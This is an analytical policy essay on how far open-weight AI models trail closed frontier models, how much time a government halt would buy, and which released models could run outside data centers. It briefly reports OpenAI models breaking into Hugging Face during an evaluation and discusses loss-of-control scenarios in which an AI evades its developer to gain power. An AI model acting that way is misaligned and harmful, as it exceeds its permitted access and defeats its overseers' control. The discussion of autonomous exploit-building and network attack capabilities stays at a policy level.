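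Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think open-weight models are taking less time to catch up with closed ones. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. For reasoning models this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

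They conclude that the catch-up time halves in each era. Three eras are weak evidence for that trend, particularly when they chose where each one starts, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of a halving. Their individual measurements are more useful. Each one shows how long it took for an open-weight model to beat a particular closed model, which is closer to what a government would want to know after a halt.

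Raschka's longer series has no obvious trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most detailed public estimate of the lag in a dangerous skill. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

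The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

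A real attack takes many steps in a row, so AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones," simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

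The longer lag on ranges might mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained work, which would matter for an AI system acting alone. AISI considers this lag weaker evidence because it had few ranges and could not tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

These results compared open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, achieved much of the same improvement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of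 Z.ai, and were writing five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Epoch's cyber index shows a similar gap. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, and five points below Mythos Preview. Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in October based on these scores, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

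Epoch counted Z.ai's lag of six to seven months back from October, which makes it look worse than AISI's figure for GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on August 21. If the model's weights were out by then, its lag at release was probably no more than about five months, well within AISI's range.

### Why the estimates disagree

Many benchmarks are public, so a developer may train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test, or fail to filter the test questions out of its training data. Either raises the model's score by more than it improves the model's general ability. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 put open-weight models about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

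The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a larger discrepancy in April 2026 when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to the set before seeing the results. It then estimated each model's overall ability with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

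P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this to all the results at once accounts for how hard each task is, so a model gains little credit for questions that every model gets right. V4 Pro did very well on several sets of such questions. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 92% for Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

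Tuning is probably only part of the explanation. V4 Pro also did poorly on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. A developer can make its model look good without tuning by choosing which results to publish.

Faults at hosting providers can make open-weight models look worse than they are. Evaluators who want to keep a test secret often rent the model from a company other than its developer. If that company has set the model up badly, the model's scores drop, and private tests are affected most. Such faults might account for some of the difference between private and public benchmarks, but they are unlikely to explain CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines it had set up itself, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark.

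Evaluators also differ in how they treat the closed models' safeguards. Mozilla notes that one popular index scores Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so the score may reflect its safeguards as well as its ability. CAISI and AISI ran some of their tests on versions of the closed models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Tests without those safeguards are the better comparison for an emergency inside a company, since staff and the model itself may not face the restrictions that customers do.

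The lag also varies by skill, but the pattern differs between evaluations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On Epoch AI's indices, by contrast, open-weight models were further behind on cyber tasks than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

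A single index can therefore mislead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on December 3. When he repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks from the same company, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag, from a related index, was 93 days.

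Even a broad set of benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Kimi K3 could beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own composite score, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. In October, Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs and found that the open-weight ones struggled even when the task was well defined. Both observations suggest that the lag in practical work is at the long end of the estimates, though neither gives a figure in months.

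### Models that companies have not released

All of these estimates measure the lag from when outsiders can test a closed model, but its developer has had it for longer. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as one reason why its four-month estimate may be too low.

Cloutier and colleagues give two figures for the delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The February date is a guess, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected partners, so a model of this kind certainly existed about two months before the public could use Fable 5.

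The private frontier is the relevant one if the emergency starts inside a company. A misaligned model could cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did during an evaluation. The time before released models catch up then runs from the day the private model reached the danger level:

Total time = delay before release + time from release until an open-weight model catches up

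If we use Cloutier and colleagues' date for Mythos, the sum for Fable 5 is 114 + 148 = 262 days, or nearly nine months. If open-weight models are eight to ten months behind on the abilities that matter, as the private benchmarks suggest, the total would be about a year.

There are two reasons not to count on the full lag. A company may keep a model's danger to itself during the months before release, as Dickson fears. Open-weight developers also have private models. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Until the weights were published, nobody else could download the finished model. If a halt began in such a period, the developer would already have the next open-weight model and would only need to upload it.

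### Which lag fits which emergency

For a loss of control that begins inside a frontier company, a reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail by nine months to a year, counted from when the private model became dangerous. An AI system trying to evade its developer and gain power would have to plan over long periods and cope with unfamiliar situations. Open-weight models trail further on cyber ranges and private benchmarks, which test those abilities better than short public questions do.

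The relevant lag is shorter for misuse in cyberattacks. Criminals get access to a closed model when the public does, or later if its safeguards hold, so the months before its release don't count. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the best published range. A cautious government should plan for the low end, because an attacker can pick whichever open-weight model is best at the task. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated these models, because it made no special effort to draw out their full capabilities.

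No comparable figure exists for biological weapons. AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other abilities. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 checked whether the model would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The lag looks short on general science questions. V4 Pro scored 90% on a graduate-level science benchmark, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But nearly all strong models now score about that high, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

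If open-weight models lag at all in the skill that makes a model dangerous, the third premise is true when a frontier model first reaches the danger level. But the premise has to stay true until somebody acts, and by then open-weight models may have reached that level too. The US government acted within three days of Fable 5's release, but by Anthropic's account an open-weight model could already reproduce the exploit demonstration behind the order.

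The tests of Kimi K3 show the same problem with a more demanding task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was far below the frontier. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

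But Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this was a fairly undemanding test.

Four publicly available closed models had cleared it before Kimi K3 did. If that is the danger level, the third premise was true when the first of them cleared it and became false when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. If the danger level is the ability to take over well-defended systems, the premise may still hold, but for less time than the general lag suggests. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

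## How much time a halt at the frontier buys

Critics of the frontier-first argument say that a halt works only until released models catch up. Once somebody publishes a model as capable as those the government has switched off, the halt no longer keeps the dangerous capability away from anybody.

A halt at the frontier buys roughly as much time as open-weight models lag behind the most capable ones, but it can be much less or much more. It depends on how late the halt comes, how much more capability people can get out of models that are already public, and how fast open-weight developers progress once the frontier has stopped.

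### A simple model

The formula below is an illustration made up for this question, not a published model. It uses four quantities:

- L is the open-weight lag, in months, on the day of the halt.
- X is how many months before the halt the frontier passed the danger level.
- E is how many months of progress elicitation adds to models that are already public.
- R is the pace of open-weight developers after the halt, divided by the frontier's pace before it.

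On the day of the halt, the best open-weight model is where the frontier was L months earlier, and the danger level is where the frontier was X months earlier. Open-weight developers therefore have L − X months of frontier progress to make up. Elicitation covers E of those months, and the developers cover the rest at pace R:

Time bought = (L − X − E) / R

If L − X − E is zero or less, a halt gains no time, because a public model is already dangerous or can soon become so.

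| Case | L | X | E | R | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lag, unchanged pace | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 months |
| Longer lag, half the pace | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 months |
| Late halt, some elicitation | 4 | 3 | 1 | any | none |

Lags of four and seven months are both within the range of the 2026 estimates, so the published evidence fits all three results. Small errors in the lag also change the results a lot. In the first case, a lag of five months instead of four increases the time bought by half.

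X is negative if the halt comes before the frontier reaches the danger level. If the lag is four months and the halt comes two months before that point, the formula gives six months, assuming open-weight developers keep their pace. They would probably slow down for the last two months' worth of progress, because they would have no stronger model to copy.

Claude Fable 5 gives a rough historical check. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model known to beat its general score, came out 145 days after the June order. If Fable 5 had been at the danger level and the government had halted every model that capable, the halt would have gained just under five months. That assumes Moonshot would have kept to its schedule without any frontier models to learn from. If Anthropic finished training Fable 5 in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis guesses, X was already almost four months by the time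 of the order.

The formula assumes smooth progress, but open-weight models improve in jumps, so a halt just before a new one is released might buy only days.

The amount of capability gained in a month of frontier progress varies. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A developer improving at the frontier's earlier pace would be moving about half as fast as the frontier after that date, which is an R of about 0.5.

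### What people can add to a released model

A published model can become more capable after its release, as the comment about Llama 3.1 405B under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* shows. Examples from s1, a public dataset that appeared seven months after Meta published the weights, could turn the model into a reasoning model.

The upgrade attracted little attention because DeepSeek had already published R1, which reasoned in the same way and cost much less to run. The commenter points out that without R1, the retrained Llama would have been the most capable open-weight reasoning model.

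The commenter expected the same to happen with more dangerous skills. They thought that once frontier models could do AI research or survive and spread on their own, people would probably be able to fine-tune Llama 4, which Meta had not yet released, to do so too. I think this goes further than the example supports. A thousand training examples can teach a model new ways to use knowledge it already has, but they probably can't give it much new knowledge.

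Data from the closed companies suggest that training after the first stage, called pretraining, can still add a lot to a model's capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of that first stage, so lower is better. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. The scores come from tests with different settings, so the comparison is rough.

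Anyone who holds a model's weights can try reinforcement learning on it, but doing it as well as Anthropic does takes money, skilled staff and many chips. E is therefore larger for a state or a well-funded company than for a hobbyist. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months E is, and a government would have to guess on the day of the halt. Methods that people discover during the halt raise R rather than E.

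The commenter wanted regulators to look at a model's perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as well as the computing power used in training. Someone replied that perplexity would never be fashionable in the policy world. In November 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on.

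Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, developers whose pretraining was limited might do more reinforcement learning instead, which could bring its own alignment risks. He would rather test the finished model's capabilities and whether it can escape monitoring, and track how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI.

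That is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can repeat the tests whenever it changes something. But nobody can test every modified copy of a public model. The commenter's approach is better suited to a decision to publish weights, because it tries to measure what people might later get the model to do.

### What sets the pace after a halt

R depends first on whom the halt covers. If it also stops open-weight developers from training new models, R could be very low. With R at 0.1, the first case in the table gives 20 months instead of two. The United States could order Amazon to stop, but it has no direct authority over Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, so a halt this broad would need China's agreement. Even then, R would stay above zero, because people could keep improving released models on machines too small for anyone to monitor.

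#### Distillation

A halt may also cut off the frontier model answers that competitors train on. If it stops only training, customers can still use the finished frontier models, and competitors can keep collecting answers to train their own. If it also stops inference, competitors can't collect new answers but can still use those they have saved.

There is some evidence that this would slow them down. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

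*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that slowing the American companies might slow everyone, without a treaty, if Chinese developers mostly follow public American models. In the model's terms, that would mean R falls well below one as soon as the frontier stops. The essay calls this idea speculation and proposes measuring how much of each non-American release derives from American models. It also says that Chinese developers wouldn't come to a standstill, because they pioneered several techniques that American companies now use.

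They can also improve their models without making them larger. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters.

#### Access to chips

Chinese developers have got around American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, says it aims to align controls on remote access to the chips with controls on shipping them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds license requirements for chips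 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to become a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. If each release still brought the same improvement, R would halve, as in the second case in the table. But this is a company's forecast, which anonymous sources passed on a week after the rule took effect, and a licensing rule may leave Moonshot with some overseas access. The reported effect on Z.ai is smaller so far. Its GLM-5.5 could slip from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

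Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies act against both distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but if it is right, they would greatly increase the time a halt buys. With a 12-month lag, a halt that came two months late would still buy ten months, even if open-weight developers kept advancing at the frontier's old pace.

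#### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress makes it easier to catch up because it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He credits rapid algorithmic progress for this.

Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, about 29,000 of these chips could do 10^26 operations in 100 days. A cluster that size is large and expensive, but many companies and governments could assemble one.

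They would also need Anthropic's methods, which it doesn't publish and which a halt would not make public. But they could still use what is already public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much the public methods alone have improved. They took a published training recipe and a published dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44 in six years, which means the computing power needed halved roughly every 13 months.

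Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, and the results might not hold at that larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses evidence that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, a developer short of chips would gain less from a new algorithm than a frontier company would, so chip controls and algorithmic progress can't be treated as entirely separate.

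R can also rise during a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. Open-weight models will be able to give the same help some months later, and a halt at the frontier won't stop people from using them that way.

A halt at the frontier could give substantially more time if open-weight developers also slow down. Suppose they are five months behind the frontier when it halts. At half the frontier's old pace, they would need ten months to catch up. If they went at half that pace for four months and then at the full pace, they would need seven.

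### Arguments that months are not enough

Campaigners for a hardware moratorium conclude that a lag of months is not a safety strategy. They argue that even perfect alignment and security at the frontier companies would help only until an open-weight model became equally capable, which on their most optimistic view would take a couple of years. They propose to stop the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters. Chip factories are much easier to find than software, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

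In the model, a moratorium works only by lowering R, which it would do slowly. Its supporters accept that existing chips would keep running, and there may already be enough of them to train a dangerous model. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this objection, since frontier training evidently takes less computing power than most outsiders thought. Skeptics also ask how hard it would be to hide a training run spread over many sites. A moratorium would therefore do little in an emergency that has already begun, but one started years earlier might mean a much lower R when the emergency came.

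Another proposal, from September 2026, applies the idea of breakout time from nuclear diplomacy to an AI pause. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react if it broke the agreement. Under the proposal, governments would set the limit on AI models far enough below the danger level that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones.

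The case for aiming so high is that AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, because each AI model speeds up work on the next, while 25 pounds of enriched uranium don't help anyone enrich another 25. If governments aim for three years and are badly wrong, they might still get one, which is about how long large institutions take to react. If they aim for one year and are just as wrong, they might get only four months.

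Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips any one organization may hold. In this version of the plan, they would probably delete the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. They would also tighten the limits whenever someone leaked a better algorithm.

Open-weight models limit how far deleting closed weights can set developers back, because everyone could still start from the best model already public. The same proposal puts the frontier one to two years from AI that can improve itself without human help, and open-weight models six to eight months behind the frontier. At the frontier's present pace, open-weight developers would therefore need 18 to 32 months to build such AI. Even if every stronger closed model is deleted, 18 months falls short of the two-year target. Halving the pace would raise that lower estimate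 to three years.

These are one advocate's guesses, but the calculation shows how much depends on timing. With the same lag and pace, a halt can gain years if it begins a year before the frontier reaches the danger level, but only months if governments wait until the frontier is already dangerous.

### What people can do in a few months

A short halt may still be useful, because a few months can be enough to find out what went wrong and warn people. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach on August 26, 2026, 36 days after OpenAI identified the attacking models as its own. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 took less than three weeks. Either could have been completed within the two months in the first case.

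A halt that simply cut the power would make diagnosis much slower, because no one could run the model. The June order reportedly left Anthropic's American staff free to run it.

OpenAI also paused its training after the breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that companies might have to pace development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. How much society can harden during a halt depends partly on whether defenders can still use frontier models.

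Finding out why a model misbehaved is much easier than making the next one safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He didn't think a pause made sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, but he considers current models an excellent source of insight. He proposes slowing development rather than halting it, so his researchers would keep their models.

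Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research before anyone can be confident that progress is safe to resume. On their view, ten months is enough time to start on the problem, and is useful mainly if governments use it to arrange a longer halt.

New laws and treaties usually take longer than the time a halt at the frontier would buy. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months, and remarked that even a lag of just under a year was short by the usual standards of legislation. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* quotes this and adds that enforcing restrictions worldwide would probably require cooperation from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia.

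Earlier agreements have been discouragingly slow. Negotiators took about 20 months to get from an interim nuclear deal with Iran in November 2013 to the final one in July 2015. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations starting later.

Executive action is much faster once the text is written. Commerce filed its remote-access rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that the preparation had taken much longer. A government that starts drafting only when the emergency begins could use up most of a two-month halt before it has anything to sign.

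Suppose that in the first case it halves R after one month by cutting off chips or distillation. The remaining month of frontier progress then takes two months to cover, so the halt buys three months in total. It would have bought four if the same restriction had been in force from the start.

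## Which released models would keep running if data centers were shut down

A published model can do harm only on a machine that can run it. Estimates of the open-weight lag measure how long it takes for a model as capable as the frontier models to become available for download, not whether people can run it on their own computers. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so nearly everyone uses them through a data center. If a government shut down whole data centers in an emergency, rather than only the frontier models inside them, most use of these large models would stop, although people would still have the files. Smaller open-weight models, which fit on a gaming computer or a laptop, would keep running.

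### How much memory a model needs

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if it holds the weights in fast memory. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Each parameter is one of the model's weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but people who run models at home usually round it to about 4 bits, which is called quantization.

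Moonshot published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 cards. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026, has 27 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs about 13.5 GB and fits on one card.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards for the weights | Smaller setups that people describe |
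|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | Laptop |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | 5 | 128 GB laptop, at about 2 bits |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 12 | Workstation under a desk |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | One server with eight AI chips |

The two models in the middle show that there is no sharp line between home and data center hardware. Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 runs on Nvidia's DGX Station, which fits under a desk. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes how one programmer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash to 81 GB by storing most of its weights in about 2 bits each. Rounding the weights this way reduces quality somewhat. The article puts the loss at 1 to 3 index points for an ordinary model at 4 bits, and slightly more for this one.

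A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Epoch AI allowed about 9 GB for this and other overhead, and concluded that an RTX 5090 could run a model of up to 40 billion parameters. This estimate assumes about 8,000 tokens of text (the word fragments that models read and write). At 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models already averaged in 2025, the text would take more than twice as much memory, and even a 27-billion-parameter model would need slightly more than the card has. This memory can be compressed, but an agent that works for hours on long documents would have little room to spare on one gaming card.

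### One server can be enough

Kimi K3 can run on a single server, so it doesn't need a whole data center. A server with eight accelerators (the specialized chips used for AI) of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of memory, which by the formula is barely enough to hold the model. The published files are slightly too large for it, at about 1,560 GB, because some of the numbers in them take more than 4 bits. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for a free program that runs models, gives the minimum as one server with eight newer chips, either Nvidia's GB300 or AMD's MI350X or MI355X. It recommends several servers only for heavy commercial traffic.

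Older chips can also run Kimi K3. A user reported on Hugging Face that it ran on two servers with eight H200 chips each, and that it generated 16.8 tokens a second for one user and about 147 a second in total for 54 requests at once.

Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Noqta, but that advice is for companies with many customers. An attacker may need to run only one copy. Many universities, companies and government agencies could house a server for one copy in their own buildings, and an order to shut down large data centers might not affect it.

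Most people would rent instead. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100 chips for $64 an hour. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* reports that cloud companies were offering hosted copies within days of the release, and advises anyone without their own cluster to use one. Both companies sell such services and so have a reason to promote renting, but the memory figures also support it. A shutdown would end this use wherever it was enforced, though small cloud providers and uncooperative countries might keep some of it going.

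A patient user might manage without accelerators that can hold the whole model. One untested plan on Hugging Face would keep most of Kimi K3 in ordinary server memory, using second-hand parts costing $6,000 to $9,000, and produce 3 to 6 tokens a second. Commenters called the prices impossible, and one thought the memory alone would cost about $50,000. The plan also assumes that the model uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, but Hyperstack puts the figure at 104 billion, so the real speed might be half the estimate. The approach does work for smaller models. Another commenter got about 15 tokens a second from DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, on server processors alone.

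### The consumer-hardware lag

The consumer-hardware lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open-weight model at that level that runs on a machine an individual can buy. Epoch AI estimated it in August 2025, for models that fit on a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500. It fitted trend lines to the scores of the best small open-weight models and the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the lines. The lag depended on the test:

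- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.
- 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.
- 12.4 months on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

These figures are more than a year old, but later scores allow a rough update. In April 2026, eight months after the release of GPT-5, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that a 27-billion-parameter model had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Qwen3.8 27B did better in August. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) notes that it finished only a point behind GLM-5.2, which is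 28 times its size.

GLM-5.2 came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 and matched it, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Qwen3.8 27B came out two months after GLM-5.2, so it was about five and a half months behind GPT-5.4. It scored a point lower than GLM-5.2, so it may have matched a slightly older closed model instead, which would make the lag a little longer. On this index, Qwen3.8 27B, which can run on one gaming card, trailed the frontier by only about a month and a half more than Epoch AI's average for open-weight models of any size.

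That probably overstates how capable small models are. On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, the 27-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-5 in April scored −42, a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes much of the small model's weakness to its size and doubts that extra reasoning can make up for it.

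Harder tests can also widen a gap. In August, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives a score of 58 for Alibaba's largest model. Artificial Analysis then added a harder test and one with private questions. On the revised index, Opus 5 scored 51 and Alibaba's model 40, so the gap grew from 5 points to 11. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on a still later version, but that score isn't comparable with its earlier 52.

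A 2026 forecast also suggests that the index overrates small models. Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on a single 32 GB card by late 2027, and called this conservative. He relied on a study of 51 open models in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model with the 40 billion parameters that fit on the card would match GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, after about 15 months (log₂(753 ÷ 40) ≈ 4.2 halvings). Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2's score on the index after two months. Either progress suddenly became much faster than the study's trend, or the index fails to measure much of what GLM-5.2 can do.

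In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects small models to match a frontier model in real use 6 to 12 months after they match it on benchmarks. Adding this to the five and a half months above gives a consumer-hardware lag in practical ability of roughly 12 to 18 months. The 6 to 12 months is a guess, so a government should not rely on the extra time. Pateder's 2029 forecast is for ordinary laptops, which are cheaper than a computer with an RTX 5090, and it implies a lag of about three years behind Mythos Preview.

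### Harms that need little computing power, and harms that need a lot

Generating one set of dangerous instructions takes very little computing power. Tunguz, an investor, ran Qwen3.8 27B locally at about 52 tokens a second, which is fast enough to produce 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, in about three minutes. Even if the disputed plan for running Kimi K3 on second-hand parts worked at half the advertised speed, it would produce as much in an hour or two. Shutting down data centers would therefore do little to stop this misuse by anyone who already had a capable enough model at home.

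Shutting down data centers might still help if it left people who want to make a pathogen with only small models. Detailed instructions for making one depend on obscure facts, which small models are worst at recalling. But someone could give the model scientific papers, which would make up for some of the facts it can't recall.

An attack that uses thousands of agents at once is much harder to run outside a data center. Osman describes running about 15 agents at a time, each using a 27-billion-parameter model, on eight gaming cards from 2020, but doesn't say how fast they worked. At that ratio, 1,000 agents would need more than 500 cards. In the Hugging Face test, two servers running Kimi K3 handled 54 requests at once, at under three tokens a second each. At that pace, 1,000 agents would need about 300 H200 chips. The tester expected better results with other settings and newer chips, but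 that many agents would still need a substantial cluster.

Small models are also slower to finish their work. Tunguz compared Qwen3.8 27B, running at home, with a DeepSeek model in the cloud on 25 tasks from his job. An AI judge rated their answers equally good, but Qwen took 7.2 seconds on average and the DeepSeek model took 1.1, partly because Qwen wrote more than twice as many tokens. The delay matters little to someone writing instructions, but it would put a group of agents at a disadvantage if they were trying to stay ahead of a company's defenders.

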